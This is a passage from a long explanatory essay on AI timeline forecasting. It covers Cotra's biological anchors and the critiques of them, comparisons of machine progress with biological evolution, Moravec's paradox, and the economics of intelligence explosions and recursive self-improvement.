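
She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them:

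| Anchor | Median training cost, in FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

The compute estimates are from Epoch AI. Alexander quotes lower ones for the neural network anchors, apparently because he uses the bottom of each range instead of the middle. Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Alexander gives 20% and 15%.

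To turn a cost into a year, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected developers to spend about a billion dollars on the largest training run by 2025, and then to double that every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Suppose a model needs 10^33 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost ten quadrillion dollars then, far more than all the money in the world. By 2040, the price and the amount needed would each have halved eight times, cutting the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to $150 billion. Spending would have risen to about $180 billion, just enough to cover it. While all three trends last, needing ten times as much computation delays the date by only about two and a half years, so anchors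 that differ enormously can still give dates in the same century.

In her combined forecast, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid looking too precise.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median estimate for transformative AI forward to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, given more weight to the possibility that training with short horizons would be enough, and seen faster progress than she had expected.

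### How far training runs have got

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24, but a twentieth of Cotra's 10^28. The short-horizon median is about 200,000 times larger than the 2025 runs, and the evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger.

These comparisons make recent models look further from the anchors than they are, because Cotra stated the computing requirements in terms of 2020 methods. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms have since become about three times as efficient every year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 240, which would make the 2025 training runs equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. In the same data, the computation used in training runs also grew about 3.6 times a year. If both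 trends continued through 2026, the largest runs would now be equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP, the bottom of the short-horizon range. This calculation is rough because an algorithm that saves computation on today's tasks may not save as much when training a transformative model.

So developers have probably passed even the adjusted lifetime anchor. This is evidence that human-scale experience is not enough for machines that learn as inefficiently as those of 2020, unless existing models turn out to be transformative once people have had time to use them. But Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, so dropping it hardly changes her forecast.

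The anchors that remain out of reach are weaker evidence about how long people must wait. Each is a guess at how much computation would be enough, and somebody could succeed with far less. This is especially clear for the evolution anchor, which forecasters have sometimes used as an upper limit because few people expect engineers to be as wasteful as natural selection. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions that limit, because the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a rich enough world for the animals to live in.

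Alexander thinks recent progress has also ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours, without yet being transformative. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the length of experience needed to give useful feedback in training, while the time horizon of a finished system is the length of task it can complete. If a network that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, long training horizons look less necessary than they did in 2020. This makes the anchors that require less computing power more plausible, which fits one of Cotra's reasons for revising her date.

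### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected this approach in 2021. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. People might need less computation than a brain uses if they understood intelligence well enough, or fail on any computer in existence if they understood it badly. Computers could therefore match the brain's computing power without machines reaching human intelligence that year.

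Yudkowsky compared computing power to electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that machines will become intelligent once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it. Alexander illustrated the worry by imagining a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so too once they can build ships as large as the moon.

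Yudkowsky expected human-level machines sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers facing a thirty-year wait with existing methods would look hard for better ones.

Defenders can reply that Cotra's model does allow for growing knowledge, since it assumes that the computation required falls every year as algorithms improve. Someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can add that constraint and get a later date, and someone who distrusts the anchors can replace them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did roughly this, according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), keeping the structure and using his own estimate of how much computation is needed. This defends the model's structure, but anyone who replaces the anchors still needs a figure for the computation, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody has good grounds for one.

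Events since 2020 partly support both sides. Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every sixteen months, and she assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder. Her rate amounted to an improvement of about 30% a year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Over ten years, the two rates differ by a factor of about 4,000. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her error therefore lay in predicting the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters could not foresee.

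Alexander draws a more favourable lesson. Researchers have been able to measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of computing power, and no new kind of AI has made those measurements useless. In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, and the median moved to 2030 for what Alexander simply calls AGI. Alexander also says that the anchors hardly affect the result, because the very high and very low ones cancel out and leave an answer close to that of the most plausible one.

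*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes both points. It argues that averaging several guesses helps when each is roughly right, but not when the person making them cannot tell which are sensible, and it takes the inclusion of the nematodes as a sign of this problem. It also treats test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it answers, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter replies that test-time compute gave about two years of progress almost for free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* includes another objection, from David Schneider-Joseph, to Cotra's estimate of how far machine learning falls short of the brain. Cotra based this estimate partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that these comparisons would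 have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020.

That last objection is hard to answer because the rest of the forecast starts from the amount of computation needed with 2020 methods. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't settle the matter either. Crox chose his inputs after five years of unexpectedly fast progress, and his result agrees with current opinion, which is partly based on the same progress.

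## Machine progress compared with biological evolution

Cotra used evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine, but other writers draw more direct lessons from it. Some argue that machines should catch up with brains soon because they have improved millions of times faster. Others argue that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers who know what they want should be able to produce it too. People often treat these as one argument, but either can fail without the other. Even if machines are improving very fast, they may still have an enormous distance to go, and showing that a machine can have human intelligence doesn't rule out that people will need a thousand years to build it.

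### Ten million times as fast

Engineers have some advantages over natural selection. Mutations arise whether or not they will help, and a useful one spreads only through the descendants of the animal that carries it. An engineer can see that most changes would be useless and skip them, borrow a part from an unrelated design, and install the result on every machine at once. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but Bostrom pointed out in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that each new copy of an artificial mind could start with everything its predecessors knew.

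Moravec wrote in 1998 that the information capacity of computers had grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems during our evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) explained that he got this figure by matching nervous systems at various dates with the memory of common large computers, counting one neuron as one bit.

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
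|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Wormlike animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | First vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| Millions | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| Hundreds of millions | Small mammals, 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| Several billion | Early primates, under 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | Apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |
| 100 billion | Humans, today | 2005 (expected) |

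Animals took 570 million years to get from the top of the table to the bottom. Computers took 65 years, which is about 8.8 million times as fast. Moravec rounded this to a hundred million years of evolution for each decade of computing. The match is rougher than it looks in the table. Moravec said he was comparing the biggest nervous systems of each period, but by his own account the dinosaurs that lived alongside those small mammals already had several billion neurons.

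Moravec also calculated the ratio between the speeds of machine progress and biological evolution by comparing doubling times. The mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms, while the power of new personal computers had doubled every year since the mid-1990s. Computer power was therefore doubling about 15 million times as fast, or about 7.5 million times as fast at the two-year doubling time of earlier decades.

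### What the ratio can show

The growth of the human brain gives a different answer. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last two to three million years, starting from about the size of a chimpanzee's. If this took 2.5 million years, and computing power doubles every two years, then:

- log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings
- 2.5 million years ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.6 million years per doubling
- 1.6 million years ÷ 2 years ≈ 800,000

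So computers have been growing about 800,000 times as fast as our ancestors' brains did. For training compute, which recently grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, doubling every six and a half months, the ratio is about 3 million. Both ratios are well below Moravec's, because brains in the human line grew about ten times as fast as his long-run trend for the largest nervous systems. The ratio for physical power is smaller still. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, estimates that human tools gained as much power in a thousand years as animals' muscles did in ten to a hundred million, a ratio of between 10,000 and 100,000.

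All these ratios support the claim that engineers can add computing power without waiting millions of years. But they don't measure how much ability each doubling adds. If computing power doubles every two years, it triples in just over three. Our ancestors' brains last tripled in size as apelike animals evolved into people who could learn calculus, and nobody thinks computers make a leap of that size every three years. Brain size is a poor guide to ability even among animals, since elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people.

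Another objection is that neurons and bits are different things. Moravec replied that the matching is arbitrary and that shifting it wouldn't change the slope. He is right, and that is enough to defend a claim about speed, but the date depends heavily on the matching. At one bit per neuron, ordinary computers would have equaled the human brain in about 2005. In his 1998 paper, Moravec had instead placed the brain's memory in its synapses, at about one byte each, which gives 8,000 times as many bits and delays the date by thirteen doublings.

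A fast rate of progress therefore doesn't show how far machines still have to go, and estimates of the total distance can grow, as Moravec's did. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) judged that the computers AI researchers used were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing. By 1998 researchers' machines were more than 500 times as fast, at about 500 MIPS. But he now estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, so the machines were still 200,000 times too slow. The two estimates don't cover quite the same abilities, but after twenty years of rapid progress he saw a gap of about the same size.

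John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted that computing power was the right measure of how far machines were from human intelligence. In his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), a response to an early version of Moravec's argument, he saw no guarantee that the ideas AI researchers then had would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. Yudkowsky later made much the same objection to Cotra's forecast.

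Moravec answered that great ideas would help but weren't necessary. Each of our ancestors, back to the first tiny vertebrates, was good enough to survive in its own time. Robots could likewise improve in small steps as long as each model was good enough to sell, with trial and error filling in where insight failed. This depends on customers buying the intermediate machines, and in robotics they often didn't. Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Language models have fit his argument better, since companies have been able to sell each generation while working on the next.

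The comparison is also flawed on the biological side, because natural selection doesn't favour intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and that an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of the selection on any species also acts on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. McCarthy added that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years at lower levels, perhaps on cells that had not yet developed sex. So the ratio compares an industry whose customers pay for computing power with a process in which brains grew only when the benefits of extra tissue outweighed its drawbacks. Engineers should progress much faster under those conditions, and the ratio is a poor measure of how good they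 are at making minds.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is better known for observing that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. This casts doubt on any single rate of machine progress. The first electronic computers did as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, but in 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot that steered by stereoscopic vision, took five hours to cross thirty metres of an obstacle course.

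Moravec explains this by the age of the skills. Our ancestors competed for hundreds of millions of years at finding food, escaping danger and protecting their young, and the survivors became extremely good at seeing and moving. Arithmetic is a recent skill, and people do it with neurons that evolved for other purposes. He estimates that tens of billions of neurons together process only about one digit a second. Early computers looked superhuman because people are so bad at arithmetic. If the brain could be rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second, a person would calculate a million times faster than those computers.

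In a 1998 paper, Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared the advance of computers to a flood slowly covering this landscape. Someone who judges by computers' progress in arithmetic or chess may badly misjudge how soon they will match humans at the abilities on the peaks.

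Moravec blamed this difficulty mainly on researchers' slow computers and didn't conclude that machines would never overcome it. He therefore expected that by about 2010, human-sized robots with 5,000 MIPS of computing power would be able to do almost any simple chore. Computers that fast were common by then, but nobody was selling such robots, so something besides computing power was missing.

Machine progress hasn't followed his map closely either. Systems trained on text could hold a good conversation, which is surely a large part of social interaction, long before any robot could clear up a kitchen as well as a person can. One likely reason is that people have written down an enormous amount of what they say to each other but have no comparable record of what their hands feel and do. If so, how long ago a skill evolved only partly explains how hard it is to engineer.

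The paradox also gives some hope to people who expect intelligent machines soon. If abstract reasoning is a recent addition that natural selection had little time to refine, it may be easier to engineer than the ability to walk across a room. Machines could then match people at intellectual work long before they reached HLMI.

### If evolution could do it

Moravec's 1978 essay also contains an early version of the argument from possibility. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and once people had engines with enough power for their weight, they surpassed biological flight within a few decades. He thought intelligent animals should give engineers similar confidence about building intelligent machines, because designing something as good as what natural selection produced can't be impossibly difficult.

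His reason was that evolution and engineering face the same search problem. The number of ways to put parts together grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither people nor nature could find a working brain by trying whole brains at random. Searching in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, is manageable because the effort grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Engineers also work in stages, and they can guess how a simple change will turn out before making it.

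Evolution found human-level intelligence without any understanding, which is supposed to show that such intelligence isn't terribly hard to find. The existence of human brains alone doesn't show this. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this argument in *The Singularity*. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, so he concludes that people can probably produce human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries. The critic Arkady Plotnitsky objected that evolution might be too complex to reproduce artificially. Chalmers replied that nobody needs to reproduce it, because any process that produces an intelligent system will do, even one that takes quite a different route. He had no conclusive argument that such a process is within reach. Because of this worry and the one about luck discussed below, he gives evolution only a secondary role and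 relies mainly on the argument that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain.

Shulman and Bostrom take the reasoning apart most carefully. They write one version of it roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence isn't hard for evolution.
3. If it isn't hard for evolution, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

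They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. They point out that the third relies on optimism about engineers, which needs evidence other than evolution. Someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the argument, because she would expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat natural selection.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

One way to avoid relying on the cleverness of engineers is to have computers repeat the process. A programmer would generate many candidate brains, test them, keep the best, vary them and test again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power this would take if the program had to simulate every neuron that natural selection had to work with:

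- 10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each = 10^24 neurons
- ten times as many, to allow for all other animals = 10^25 neurons
- a billion years of evolution in one year of running time = 10^34 neuron-seconds simulated every second

Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a simple model and around ten billion with the most detailed models. A model that lumps neurons together might need only one FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, although the inputs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10^34. Running for a year at the speeds in their stated range would take between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which includes Cotra's evolution anchor.

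The fastest supercomputer at the time of the estimate performed 10^16 FLOP per second. Computers were then improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, and at that rate a century of progress would barely have reached the bottom of the range. LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, is still more than four trillion times too slow to reach it.

Engineers could certainly use less computation than an exact rerun of evolution would need. They could select for intelligence alone, avoid mutations that are always fatal, and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't find a basis for estimating the reduction, and say it might be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. Simulating the animals' surroundings would require more computation. They doubt that a good test environment has to look much like nature, but if a sceptic insists on realistic physics, the estimate can grow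 without limit. Letting robots evolve in the real world would avoid the simulation but might take millions of years.

They conclude that this version of the argument probably fails, and the systems people have built don't depend on it. Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every weight in a network, whereas natural selection depends only on whether a whole animal leaves descendants, so backpropagation provides a large efficiency gain of the kind they had in mind.

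### The luck that nobody could notice

Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain why we can't infer this from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, because observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

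How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist (more exactly, from all those in some relevant class). Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and have a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so learning that you are there makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the **self-indication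 assumption**, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. You should therefore start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning your room number brings you back to even odds.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should believe that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. She should believe this even if all the other evidence, including fossils, made the opposite a trillion trillion times as likely. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But it draws a remarkably strong conclusion about biology from the fact that one exists. The same rule would also make her certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like her, provided she initially gave that any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom understand why many people would rather not rely on the assumption.

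Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of human intelligence is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve. Anyone defending the evolutionary argument then needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Other clever animals provide some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our own ancestors. If similar traits also evolved in other lineages, they probably weren't very hard to evolve.

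Roth (2015), in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence*, lists insects, octopuses, cichlid fish, crows, parrots, whales, elephants and primates among the groups in which these traits evolved independently. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl with a cork. It probes the bowl and goes back to its lair several times, then wraps one tentacle round the cork and pulls. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

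This is strong evidence against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use. But luck may have been needed elsewhere. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been extremely improbable. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains easy to extend. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many groups, but all of them use proteins inherited from a common ancestor. And an octopus's way of thinking may not be able to develop into general intelligence, just as making a chess program better at chess would not make it generally intelligent.

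Evolution could also have needed luck to get from the intelligence of crows to that of humans, since no other living species has reached human level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may usually end up the only one. People have driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

The timing of evolution helps a little with these gaps. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson considered the possibility that intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares this to hearing only from people who managed to pick several locks by trial and error within an hour. For them, the hard locks took about equally long to open, however much they differed in difficulty, and the time left at the end was usually about as long as the time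 between locks. The Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance that a successful planet would finish as early as ours did is (4.4 ÷ 5.5)^7, or 21%. With hundreds of steps it would be practically zero, so if this model is right, there were only a few hard steps.

Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same dates. We have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier, which suggests that it is much longer and that intelligence is rare. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. But if the process depended on a few rare events long ago, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, those events would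 matter little to engineers, because a computer needs neither.

Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even one would undermine the argument, since it could be what engineers have to reproduce. Today's language models are strong at mathematics and writing, which no chimpanzee can do, but this may not show that they have passed such a step, because they learned from text written by people, who had already passed it.

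## From human level to beyond it

There is no obvious reason for machines to stop at human level. Chess programs were weaker than the best players for decades, beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. A human-level machine would also have some advantages over people because it ran on a computer. It is more disputed whether machines would go much further by designing better machines.

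### Advantages that need no self-improvement

Most neurons can fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip completes billions of steps a second. A machine wouldn't necessarily think millions of times as fast as a person, because billions of neurons work at once and a program may need many steps to do the work of one neuron. But engineers can move a program, unlike a brain, to faster chips, as in Bostrom's calculation of a hundredfold gain in fourteen years.

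A machine can also be much larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in that time, so the parts of one machine could be in different cities and still exchange signals as quickly as distant parts of a brain.

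Copying probably matters most. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many automated researchers OpenAI could run on the computers it already has. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The calculation uses tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce:

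- OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day
- a model produces about 5 × 10^5 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day
- 10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

The estimate has a margin of error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies, by comparison, employ thousands. But the estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. That could easily be wrong, since developers often get better answers by letting a model generate more text, which costs more.

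Copies can also share what they learn later. A network's knowledge is in its weights, so if developers train one copy in a new field, they can give every other copy the same skill by sending it the new weights.

These advantages would let machines get through far more work than people, but they wouldn't necessarily make any single machine cleverer. Copies of one system will also tend to make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. So the ease of copying machines isn't enough to show that they will become superintelligent.

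### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, the new one would surpass it. The new machine could then do the same, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959.

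Good also thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument is about what would happen after someone built one, so it doesn't depend on the date.

In 2010 Chalmers set the argument out in numbered premises, which come to this:

1. There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there are, there will soon be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
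3. If there are machines like that, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence, before too long.

"Before long" again means within centuries, while "soon" means within decades. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above that of the most intelligent human as that person's is above a mouse's. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

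Chalmers supports the second premise by distinguishing methods that people can easily improve from methods they can't. He points out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. But developers who have trained a human-level machine can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. So although the shift from copying brains to training networks weakened Bostrom's case that machines would reach human level, it strengthens the case that they would go on to surpass it.

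Networks that learn only by imitating human writing might stay at about the level of the writers. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and coding, developers now let models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This requires a quick and reliable way to check the results, so it may work much less well in a field such as biology, where an experiment can be slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

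### Improvements that shrink

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each machine can build a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, and enough steps will lead to superintelligence.

Machine intelligence could level off even if each machine builds a better one, as Good expected. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, so the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the system that started the sequence, no matter how many generations follow.

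Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects the gains to grow rather than shrink. He thinks the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that a little more ability can matter a great deal. But Turing was working near the beginning of his field, and a machine that has already found a thousand improvements may have much more trouble finding the next one.

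The philosopher David Thorstad replies to Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. According to a summary of the paper, he objects to Bostrom's suggestion that the intelligence of artificial systems has been doubling every eighteen months. He thinks hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence.

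This is a fair complaint about casual talk of intelligence doubling, but how serious it is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds ten points to a test score. The returns are diminishing if one counts points, but constant if every ten points represents a tenfold increase in ability. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has the same problem, because if it works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some other.

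He therefore restates the argument without the concept of intelligence. The new version requires an ability that machines can use to build other machines with more of the same ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. It also requires a connection between that ability and the ones people care about. Otherwise machines might become extraordinary programmers without getting much better at science or diplomacy.

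### A simple growth model

Economists avoid the problem of scale by asking how much a software improvement speeds up the search for the next one. They measure the quality of AI software by how much computation it saves. Their model assumes that machines do all the research and that the stock of computers stays fixed, so doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers.

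Two numbers then determine what happens. If doubling the research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^a, then a is the return to research effort. If doubling S makes the next improvement harder to find by a factor of 2^b, then b is how quickly ideas become harder. Since research effort grows in step with S:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(a−b)

Growth speeds up when a is larger than b, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows down when a is smaller. If they are equal, S keeps doubling at regular intervals. The following table uses b = 1 and assumes the first doubling takes one year.

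| | a = 1.2 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 0.87 years | 1.23 years |
| Third | 0.76 years | 1.52 years |
| Tenth | 0.29 years | 6.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 7.7 years | No limit |

With a = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The times form a geometric series, 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which converges to about 7.7, so in the model software becomes infinitely good during the eighth year. This can't happen, so something must slow growth before then, but machines might already be far beyond people by the time it does.

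With a = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. Progress could slow even if machines did all AI research. Even so, ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better in thirty years, which could be enough to take machines well past human level without an explosion.

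An older version of the argument uses the same arithmetic for hardware. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are machines running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. If this continued, the doubling times would add up to four years. But chips have to be made in factories, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because developers can use a better program in research almost immediately.

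### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues report an attempt by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill to estimate a and b from the history of AI research. Ho and Whitfill compared progress in three areas of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of a ÷ b lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes slowing growth.

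Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation:

- each doubling takes 2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76 times as long as the last
- progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂ 10 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings
- if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, those doublings take about 17 months in total

After that, researchers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. This assumes that a and b stay the same and nothing else slows progress. The same series reaches infinity only about two months later, so the model is clearly unreliable by then, and perhaps well before.

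The value of a also looks high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues say that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. If both a and b were halved, progress would still accelerate, because that depends on their ratio, which would stay the same. But it would accelerate more slowly, because the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between a and b. Each doubling would then take about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

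Chan and colleagues discuss several possible errors in the ratio. Computing power grew rapidly during the years in the data, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. If so, the ratio is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it too low. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because people in neighbouring fields contribute too.

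Progress would also depend on how long each round of AI improvement takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the third doubling takes less than three. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't approach infinity at a definite date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If each generation took three months and improved on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, progress would still be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity. Developers may also be able to shorten each round by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

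### Computing power for experiments

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, which could be a large omission. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. If a company replaced 2,000 researchers with 20 million copies of a machine and bought no more chips, each copy would have at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power that one researcher has now.

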